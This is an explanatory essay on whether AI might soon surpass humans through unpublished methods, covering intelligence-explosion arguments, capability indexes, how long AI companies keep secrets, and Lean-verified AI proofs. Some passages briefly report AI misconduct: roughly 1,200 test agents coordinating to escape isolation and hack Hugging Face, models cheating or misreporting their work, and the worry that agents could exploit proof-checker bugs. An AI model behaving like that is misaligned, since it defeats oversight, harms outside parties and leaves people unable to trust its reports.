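# Could an AI System Soon Outpace Human Intelligence by Means Not Publicly Known, and What Evidence Would Settle It?

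## What would it mean for an AI to outpace human intelligence by unknown means?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people would otherwise do by thinking, such as answering questions, writing programs or proving theorems. Computer scientists have argued since the 1960s about whether such software could out-think the people who build it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI now writes most of the code inside the companies that build it. Those companies also use their newest systems internally before the public sees them. An AI might therefore outpace people by a route the public doesn't know about, either because a developer is keeping it secret or because nobody has found it yet. "Soon" means within roughly five years, by the end of 2031.

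### A machine that designs better machines

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

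That argument relies mostly on its definition, since a machine that beats everyone at everything also beats everyone at machine design. But a much less general system could also start the self-improvement loop. If it was superb at AI research and mediocre at law and poetry, it could build a successor that was better at the rest. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, reports one AI researcher's similar point that AI research might be the only thing anyone needs to automate.

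The argument does not establish how fast the loop would run. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, so whether progress speeds up or stalls depends on whether the system's ability to find improvements grows faster than the difficulty of finding them. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. His prediction about the design was closer. He expected a very large artificial neural network that learned partly from reward and punishment, which roughly describes a 2026 system, though he also thought miniature radio transmitters might connect the neurons.

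Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, split the loop into three parts: AI can improve AI software, improve chip design, and, with robots, build more chips. The software loop has the shortest delay, since training a new leading model takes about three months, while building a new chip factory takes years. That is why much of the current debate concerns a *software intelligence explosion*, in which progress keeps accelerating without more chips. "Software" here covers everything except the chips: training algorithms, refinements made after training, artificial training data, and better ways to use computing power while a model works on an answer.

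### How developers make a model

A modern AI system is built around a *model*, a neural network whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers. Developers start with random numbers and use a training program to adjust them repeatedly on thousands of specialised chips. The computing power this takes is called *compute*. Running the finished model and testing research ideas also take compute.

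Training begins with *pretraining*, in which the model repeatedly predicts what comes next in a very large body of text and code. After each prediction, the program adjusts the model's parameters to make the right continuation slightly more likely. Developers track progress with *log-perplexity*, or pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen before, so lower is better. The resulting model has learned a great deal but is awkward to use, because it may well follow a question with another question.

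*Post-training* turns the model into a useful system. Some of this is imitation of good answers. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training program strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. In mathematics and programming, a *verifier*, such as a proof checker or a software test, can automatically decide which attempts succeeded. Chan and colleagues point out that people may struggle to write useful examples for a system that is better than they are, and a verifier avoids the need for those examples. It is unclear how many fields have anything like a verifier. In biology, the feedback often has to come from slow and expensive work in the real world.

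An *agent* is a model that uses tools in a loop. It takes an action, such as running a program or filling in a form, receives the result, and chooses the next action. OpenAI's list of jobs for its GPT-6 Astra model includes updating customer records, analysing scientific data, and installing and testing software.

### Four meanings of "outpace"

According to *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* distinguishes speed, collective and quality superintelligence. Quality is worth splitting in two, since beating the best expert in one field is very different from beating the best experts in nearly all fields. "Outpacing" can therefore mean four things, and AI's current standing is different for each.

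One meaning of "outpace" is plain speed, which AI has had for years in the narrow sense that a model produces text faster than anyone can type. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a mode that generates text up to 2.5 times faster, and a formalization of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (a translation into a form that a computer can check) in 30 hours. Writing quickly doesn't make a model quick at every task. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task in simulated timings. An earlier model took about 75 minutes and scored lower.

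Many copies of an AI model can also already work at once. Training a model takes 100 to 1,000 times more compute than running it, by Hastings-Woodhouse's figures, so a company that can train one can run a great many copies. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reaches expert level at research and costs about as much to run as today's systems, a single leading developer's present compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Copies can already organise themselves, sometimes in ways nobody wanted. In a 2026 security test that was supposed to keep them isolated, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated over a makeshift message board and hacked into the company Hugging Face.

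Adding workers helps most when a job can be divided into parts. *Superintelligence 5* notes that ten people looking for one fact online will find it only a bit sooner than one person would. Many competent researchers also can't necessarily do what one brilliant researcher can.

In single fields, AI has already passed the best people, at chess in 1997 and at Go in 2016. It has now done so in some original research too. Anthropic's new models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, and AI has proved mathematical results that experts had been unable to prove. This third meaning matters because of the loop above. If AI passes people in AI research, it may then pass them in other fields.

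AI has not outpaced humans in nearly all fields at once. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days, and that current systems sometimes cheat or misreport their own work. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that matches people across the board, and "jagged" means that its abilities are uneven.

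### Easy questions that AI gets wrong

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested how jagged AI abilities are. They collected 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge, in 136 families of four close variants. One question shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers gave each of 18 models every question six times.

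On a single try, the five best models got 96% to 98% right. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, or sixteen correct answers in a row. By this measure, the same five models averaged 86%, with GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92%. The scoring is severe, since a model that never misses on three of the variants but misses once in six tries on the fourth gets only a third of the credit for that family.

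Visual errors made up 73% of the wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Extra reasoning did little to reduce them. Cutting Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low lowered its sixteen-in-a-row score by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following questions, but by only 3 on visual ones. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 questions, also found consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that people find easy.

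Human volunteers with pen and paper answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on one try, which is lower than the best models managed across the whole set, so the exam does not show that people beat AI. Nobody tested people for sixteen in a row, but if they made errors at random, a person with that success rate would answer sixteen questions correctly about one time in five. The questions also cover only known weak spots, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those on which at least one model from earlier in 2026 had failed. These weak spots are shrinking. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 50% on the sixteen-in-a-row measure, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 74%.

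The more reliable finding is that people and models have different strengths. People did best on images and worst on mathematical and rule-following questions, while the models did the reverse. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so models tended to do worse in the categories where people did better. An AI can therefore be far ahead of people at some tasks while behind at others, and there may never be a single day when it catches up with them.

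### Putting one number on a model

A *capability index* combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into a single score. This is useful because once every new model scores near 100% on a benchmark, it can no longer distinguish them, and results on a harder benchmark aren't directly comparable with the old ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

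The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* then gives the score to expect when a model takes a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model's expected score on a benchmark is 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the expected score rises with capability near that point. ARC-AGI has a steep slope, so a model needs about 13 more index points to climb from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, which is equally difficult but has a gentler slope, it needs about 35 points. A statistical program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the observed scores. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

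A score of 160 on Epoch's index would mean that a model leads GPT-5 by half the margin by which GPT-5 leads Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It would not show whether the model reasons better than a physicist, because the scale is anchored to those two models and not to people. The index is more useful for tracking change over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind it, proposes using the method to detect rapid accelerations in AI capabilities. Direct trials are a better guide to the level of ability. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its index.

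### Unknown to whom?

"Unknown means" also covers several situations, and evidence about one can be worthless for another.

A *withheld method* is a technique that a developer uses but has not published. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, for example, left out the model's training method, its size and the contents of its training data. Outsiders can still find out about a withheld method when staff change jobs, when rivals discover it independently, or when a publicly available product performs better than published techniques could explain for the compute that went into it.

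A *withheld result* is a model, measurement or finding that is kept hidden, though the technique behind it may be entirely public. Anthropic's two black-hole solutions, which date from the testing period before the release of the new models on 9 November 2026, were withheld results until the company told anyone about them. Studying the products then on sale would not have revealed them. Evidence of a withheld result has to come from the company or from somebody with access to it, which is why Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider making AI companies report standard measures of research automation to governments and outside auditors.

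An *undiscovered method* is one that nobody has found yet. We can name only past examples, such as the method for building a modern language model, which was undiscovered in 1965. Good wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later machines, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" An auditor with full access to every AI company would find no trace of an undiscovered method, and a year without leaks would be evidence only about withheld methods. The only evidence about undiscovered methods is indirect, such as whether human brains learn from far less data than AI needs, or how often past research has produced a large surprise.

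A method can also go from undiscovered to withheld in a day, when a company finds it and keeps it secret. If the company's own AI found it, very few people might know.

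## What do AI companies keep from the public, and how long do such secrets last?

Staff at a leading AI company normally have a better model than its customers do, partly because testing takes time. The company may also hold a model back because it costs too much to run for millions of people, or because criminals could misuse it. It usually hides its training methods so that rivals can't copy them. How far ahead this could put a company depends on how long it can keep a secret and how much progress it can make in that time. Secrets that have since come out give a rough idea of both.

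### Internal models and unpublished methods

In six papers dated 4 December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous open problem in topology, the mathematics of shape. The conjecture was that any space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously must also match it smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with the function y = x³. The function is smooth, but its inverse, the cube root, has a vertical tangent at zero, so the function matches the number line with itself continuously in both directions but smoothly in only one. Other matchings of the number line with itself are smooth in both directions. The OpenAI model constructed "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary sphere continuously but have no matching with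 it that is smooth in both directions.

Outsiders can check the central result without access to the model. OpenAI published a second proof in Lean, a language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated definitions and axioms. The checker accepted this proof, which shows that an exotic sphere exists, and that is enough to disprove the conjecture. The Lean proof doesn't cover the papers' further results, such as the existence of infinitely many exotic spheres, so human readers have to check those.

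But OpenAI credited the papers only to an unnamed internal model. The papers are solid evidence that the company withheld a result. However, a proof is equally convincing whoever or whatever found it, so checking this one gives no clue to when the model finished training, how much compute that took, or whether OpenAI used a new training method that it has withheld.

Anthropic has an internal model called "Model 4", which reportedly finished training in October 2026, so it was little more than two months old at most by early December. Anthropic's newest products then were Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November. They are the same underlying model with different access rules. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields have to apply for Mythos. Most outside testers therefore can't measure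 the model's full abilities in those fields, where a hidden ability would be especially dangerous.

Evidence about unpublished training methods is scarcer. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), omits most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This suggests that Anthropic knows something useful that its rivals don't, though not necessarily a new technique. Rivals could also learn a lot from facts such as how Anthropic divides its compute between experiments.

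A company's private account of itself may also differ only slightly from its public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August 2026. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a true figure above 2 was plausible.

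Companies sometimes volunteer information. In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its pretrained models, including one internal model. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed this as "rare transparency" but wanted to see how much compute each model took to train.

### The encryption flaws of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had already told the US government. They named no algorithm, restricted access to the findings, and declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how long the companies kept the secret, beyond their own phrase "in recent months".

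The statement still reveals a fair amount. Since the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, nobody can fix them with a software patch, and anyone who relies on an affected system will have to replace it. The companies also said that the flaws don't affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer encryption methods that rest on different mathematics and that governments want in place before quantum computers can break the old ones. Those standards mainly replace today's public-key systems, which let strangers exchange secret messages and sign documents online, so the flaws are probably somewhere in those systems, though it isn't clear where. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that the companies left open whether the flaws affect elliptic-curve mathematics, on which bitcoin's signatures depend.

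It is even harder to tell how serious the flaws are. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that breaks codes and protects government communications, called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". On the same day it joined two other federal bodies in a statement that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both could be true if the attack works but is still very expensive. The companies' behaviour may be a better guide than the statements. They had planned to move their systems to post-quantum encryption several years from now, but they now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

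Anthropic does publish some findings of this kind. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes in detail two attacks discovered with its Claude Mythos Preview model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other was a new way to attack a cut-down version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. The company seems to have published the harmless findings and restricted the dangerous ones, so what it publishes probably understates what its models can do in this field.

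Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months of each other, which is the strongest clue to how long the secret could last. Neither could have relied on being the only one to know for long. They acknowledged this when they wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs".

### From finished model to public release

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, on 14 March 2023. On 30 November 2022, it launched ChatGPT with an older model, GPT-3.5. Millions of people formed their first opinion of AI from that model while OpenAI was testing a much better one. According to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, the new model scored around the top 10% of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, while GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10%.

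Some people outside OpenAI knew about GPT-4 before its release. Bill Gates later described a demonstration in September 2022 in which the model got 59 of 60 multiple-choice biology questions right. Microsoft put GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in February 2023 but confirmed this only on the day of the official release, so for about five weeks members of the public used GPT-4 without knowing it. None of this helped anyone build a copy. No open model (one that anybody can download and run) clearly matched GPT-4 until about mid-2024, nearly two years after GPT-4 finished training.

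OpenAI's next big advance was a method as well as a model. In November 2023, when the company's board briefly dismissed its chief executive, Reuters reported that some researchers had warned the board about a powerful discovery. Reuters linked the discovery to a project called Q*, which could solve mathematics problems at the level of a primary-school pupil. Within days, people were speculating that OpenAI had found out how to build general intelligence.

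On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. If Q* was an early stage of the same work, as later reporting suggested, OpenAI had the beginnings of the method at least ten months before the public saw it. The method brought large gains, but only in some fields. On AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students, OpenAI reported that its best ordinary model solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. On some writing tasks, people preferred the older model's answers.

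OpenAI didn't publish o1's training recipe, and it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly to prevent rivals from copying it. This kept the company ahead for about four months. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, an open model that scored 79.8% on AIME, against 79.2% for the version of o1 then available. DeepSeek also published a paper explaining its method, reinforcement learning with a verifier that checks the final answers. The training favours attempts that do better than the model's average on the same problem. An experimental version trained this way, starting without human examples of reasoning, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME.

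The rumours had given DeepSeek very little useful information. The release of o1 helped more because it proved that the approach worked. OpenAI had also published charts showing that the model's scores rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and more computing time per answer. The other things DeepSeek needed were already public, including several years of research on getting models to reason step by step.

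### How quickly rivals catch up

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the first open model to reach a given level of capability typically arrives about four months after the first closed model to do so. Open models took much longer to match GPT-4.

The four-month open lag is counted from when outsiders can first measure the closed model, so it leaves out the months when only the company's staff could use it. Adding GPT-4's seven months before release gives eleven months between a company finishing a model and everyone being able to download an equivalent. Other closed developers will often build an equivalent sooner.

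A model's release may also help competitors catch up. Developers can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a practice called distillation, and in early 2025 OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing this. Outsiders cannot distill a model that a company never releases, so an unreleased model might keep its lead for longer than four months.

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental internal model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and that it would not release anything as good at mathematics for several months. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. On 27 November DeepSeek released an open model that also solved five of the six. So OpenAI had no real lead over its closest competitor and led open developers by about four months, even though none of them could have copied its model's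 answers at scale. The problems and the official standard of success were public, which must have helped the other developers.

### Three older secrets

AI companies have been secretive for only a few years, so none of their secrets could have lasted a decade, as some government secrets have.

Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, perhaps by courier. In January 1970 James Ellis, who worked at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, argued in an internal paper that this wasn't necessary. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. The receiver picks two large prime numbers, multiplies them, and publishes only the product, n. The sender turns the message into a number m and calculates:

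c = mⁿ mod n

The sender multiplies n copies of m together, divides the result by n, and sends the remainder, c. Anyone who knows the two primes can easily recover m, but as far as anyone then knew, there was no practical way to do it with only n.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea of public-key cryptography in November 1976. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman produced RSA, a close relative of Cocks's system, in 1977. GCHQ was therefore ahead by nearly seven years on the idea and by between three and four on a working method. The idea was a big conceptual step, but GCHQ made little practical use of it, so outsiders had nothing to notice. The lead ended only because others made the same discovery. In December 1997, almost 28 years after Ellis's paper, GCHQ revealed that it had been first.

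Another cryptographic secret lasted longer, about 16 years. In the mid-1970s IBM was designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher for the US government, with advice from the NSA. By 1974 its team had discovered *differential cryptanalysis*, in which an attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and compares the coded versions. If certain differences turn up more often than they should by chance, they reveal something about the key. The NSA already knew about the technique, and IBM agreed to keep it secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered it and published it in 1990. Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, confirmed the earlier discovery in 1994. The technique could break several other ciphers of the time.

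People could see signs of this secret but misinterpreted them. IBM had chosen the substitution tables inside DES to resist the attack, but it wouldn't explain its choices. Critics suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness in the tables. They were right that the standard's key was too short, but wrong about the tables. Biham and Shamir found that replacing the tables with random ones made the cipher much easier to break.

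After Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, physicists around the world published freely about it through 1939. In 1940 American physicists started holding back their papers so that Germany couldn't use them. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had recently co-discovered spontaneous fission, was serving in the air force in early 1942. He visited a university library in Voronezh to see whether anyone had responded to his work. Nobody had, and he noticed that the leading American fission researchers had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that they were secretly working on a weapon, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

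Flerov had worked this out within two years of the silence beginning and more than three years before the public learned of the atomic bomb. Spies in Britain had also been sending Moscow documents about the bomb since the autumn of 1941, so it is hard to tell how much his letter mattered. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. Getting from laboratory samples to a weapon that could destroy a city took an enormous amount of secret engineering, but much of the basic physics had been in the journals since 1939.

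### When silence is evidence

Flerov could learn something from the silence because it was surprising. Physicists had published nearly a hundred papers on fission in about a year, and the most active of them had no ordinary reason to stop together. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why this matters:

odds of a secret after the silence = odds before × (chance of silence if there is a secret ÷ chance of silence if there isn't)

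Suppose, for illustration, that the journals had a 95% chance of going quiet if there was a secret programme and a 5% chance if there wasn't. Their silence would then make the odds of a secret programme 19 times higher. But an AI company that has published almost nothing about its training methods for years might have a 99% chance of staying silent if it had made a breakthrough and a 95% chance if it hadn't. Its silence would then multiply the odds of a breakthrough by only 1.04, so someone who had put them at 1 to 20 should now put them at about 1 to 19.

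AI companies have ordinary reasons to be silent. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for omitting details from its GPT-4 report. Both would have applied just as well if the model had contained many small improvements and no large discovery.

Even the silence Flerov noticed was evidence only that a programme existed, not that it had succeeded. When American physicists began to withhold their papers, the US government had only just made its first grant, of $6,000, for uranium research. Nobody achieved a controlled chain reaction until December 1942, several months after Flerov's letter. People often hide research because it might lead to something important, well before they know whether it will.

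It is also hard to tell from an organisation's silence what it is hiding. Critics of DES knew that IBM and the NSA were hiding something about the tables, but they guessed wrong about what it was. People who read about Q* in 2023 and imagined a general superintelligence were closer, since OpenAI did have something new, but it turned out to be a model that was much better at mathematics and programming and not much better at writing. A lack of suspicious behaviour is weak evidence that there is no secret, because GCHQ gave outsiders no reason to suspect that it had invented public-key cryptography.

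### How large a lead could be hidden now

The longest-kept of these secrets lasted because very few people outside government were looking for the same thing. Hardly anyone did public research on cryptography in 1974, whereas AI in 2026 is a very crowded field. Thousands of researchers at competing companies build on the same published research, staff move between those companies, and a company that spends billions of dollars on a model needs to sell something made with it.

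A hidden lead of several months on a finished model is therefore normal, and a lead of about a year on an important training method is plausible. A narrow finding that few people are looking for, or that a government wants to suppress, could stay hidden for years. The recent cases don't support the idea that one company is secretly five or ten years ahead of all the others in AI generally.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the two models that fix the scale of Epoch's capability index, give a rough sense of how much progress a year's lead represents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, and GPT-5, which scores 20 points higher, in August 2025. That gap of about 14 months is also roughly the time between the first reports of Q* and DeepSeek's release of an open model that matched o1. A company with a general lead of that length would have had something like GPT-5 when everyone else had Claude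 3.5 Sonnet. That lead would have been very valuable, but GPT-5 was far from outdoing the best experts in nearly all fields.

The real limit could be higher, because we can only measure the secrets that came out. A list of famous cryptographic secrets written in 1996 would have left out GCHQ's, which was still secret. If an AI company has a secret today that will stay hidden until 2040, no study of past leaks can include it.

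If AI progress sped up, a lead of a few months would also mean a larger gap in capability between a company's internal and public models. At the pace of 2024 and 2025, the seven months OpenAI held GPT-4 before releasing it would amount to about 10 points on Epoch's index. If an internal model tripled a company's rate of progress, seven months would amount to about 30 points, or one and a half times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The delay would still look ordinary to outsiders who knew only when the company finished and released its models.

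## Must an AI rely on people to test its ideas and interpret the results?

A company's lead of a few months would matter most if its internal model could use the time to pull much further ahead. There is a common reason for doubting that any model could. An idea is only a guess until somebody tries it out, and trying things out is supposed to be a job for people. In steps, the argument goes like this:

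1. Thinking alone doesn't produce new knowledge, because ideas need tests.
2. Tests need people, either to run them or to work out what the results mean.
3. So an AI can go no faster, and no further, than people allow.

The first step is mostly right, but the second holds only in some fields. Even where both hold, the conclusion is less reassuring than it sounds, because people may allow a great deal.

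### "Thinkism"

The technology writer Kevin Kelly gave the best-known version of the argument in *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog, The Technium. He used the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems, and wrote that without experiments "an intelligence can have thoughts but not results". He argued that nobody could discover how cells age by reading every existing paper and thinking hard, because the papers don't contain the answer. Someone has to run experiments, and living things take days, months or years to respond. In his view, physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A simulation can run faster than the process it models, but scientists still have to check it against that process.

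These examples support the first step much better than the second, because the AI is held up by a cell or a collider rather than by a person. Kelly thought it very possible that a machine would out-think us by 2045, but predicted that not much would happen the next day. *The Thinkism Fallacy*, a shorter restatement on The Technium, comes closer to the second step, since it adds that solving problems also takes imagination, perseverance and intuition, which people can supply. Kelly later became more sceptical about the machines themselves. Kelly (2017) listed the idea that intelligence can expand without limit among the assumptions behind the expectation of superhuman AI, and saw no evidence for it.

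The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give people a larger role. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on their joint paper, Narayanan separates inventing a method from building products with it, and both from the products' slow spread through society. Developers learn what to fix by watching people use their products, so slow adoption also slows further development. One of his examples is self-driving cars, which took decades. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, he and Kapoor argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, so a system can't remove them by improving itself.

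If they are right, secrecy would hold an AI back. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts their view with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation in a research lab. If only its makers use a model, it gets no feedback from anyone else. That would seriously handicap an AI meant to run hospitals but matter little for one meant to prove theorems.

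Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects AI to be far more powerful than Narayanan and Kapoor do, but he accepts much of their argument. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he listed five things that limit what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the complexity of some systems, constraints from people (such as laws and habits), and the laws of physics. He thought only the laws of physics were fixed, and that a very intelligent system could, given time, design quicker experiments, get more out of each one, or find legitimate ways around a slow institution. He guessed that, even with these limits, AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, about a tenfold acceleration.

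### How far old data can stretch

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has long warned that superhuman AI could be disastrous, thinks people badly underestimate how much a few observations can reveal. In his 2008 essay *That Alien Message*, he claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple on a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

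Three frames are certainly enough to measure an acceleration. If the apple's heights are y₀, y₁ and y₂, and the frames are a time Δt apart, then:

acceleration = (y₂ − 2y₁ + y₀) / Δt²

At 30 frames a second, the part in brackets comes to about 1.1 centimetres downwards, which a webcam could just about register. But Newton's theory also fits that number, as do countless others. Near the Earth's surface, Einstein's corrections to Newton are about one part in a billion, far too small for a webcam to detect. Yudkowsky allowed for this by writing only that relativity would be under consideration and might not be the favourite. An AI can list and rank theories by thinking, but to choose between them it needs an observation for which they predict different results.

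His argument is stronger for data that people have already collected. Kelly's essay mocks a scenario in which a new AI cracks protein folding in a few hours. Proteins are chains that fold into shapes, and finding one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many of these shapes from the chain alone, often about as accurately as an experiment and in far less time. DeepMind trained it on roughly 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over half a century. Kelly was right that the data had to come from laboratories, but wrong to find the speed absurd. Nobody knows how many other large datasets contain answers that people have missed.

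### Where a program does the checking

AlphaZero, another DeepMind system, learned chess in 2017 from only the rules. It played millions of games against itself and improved by reinforcement learning. The rules determined who won each game, so no person had to judge its moves. Running on thousands of chips, it overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, after four hours of training. In a later 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

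Chess is an unusually easy case because a computer can play out a whole game perfectly in an instant. But mathematics now has a verifier that is nearly as good, a small program called the *kernel* that checks proofs written in Lean. In November 2026 it underwent a very large test.

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how prime numbers are spread out. A standard formula estimates how many primes lie below a given number, and the hypothesis limits how far off that estimate can be. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by no more than about 1.1 million. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis and of a more general version. Alpöge had used an internal AI model, according to Tao (2026) in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes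 singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

Nobody could have checked that by reading it, but the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out eight days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to judging AI-written Lean code.

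Buzzard's first question is whether the formal statement matches the theorem mathematicians have in mind. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement, name it "TheRiemannHypothesis", and then prove something different. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted. Computers could check the rest, including whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it relies on a bug in the kernel. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools matched Alpöge's theorem to Mathlib's statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists 175,187 modules that compiled without an error. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran these checks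 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. One independent checker processed the entire proof in under 28 minutes.

AI models had become very good at finding kernel bugs, and some people worried that an agent might exploit one instead of doing the hard work of a proof. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* never having seen an agent try this unless asked to, but he still wanted a safer checker. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote one, called con-leche, under Breitner's close supervision, along with a proof that its checking method is sound if standard set theory is. The checker was ready in time for the Riemann proof.

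AI helped to find the proof, wrote one of the programs that checked it, and ran many of the checks. Only a short statement and the definitions behind it depended on human judgement, and people had settled those before the proof existed. So the second step of the argument fails in this case, at least for testing.

Finding the proof did take months of expert guidance. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and how he credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late on. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes him as writing, "This time Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." But Torres also cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that most of the results OpenAI released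 in October 2026 came from a single prompt, so that much guidance isn't always necessary.

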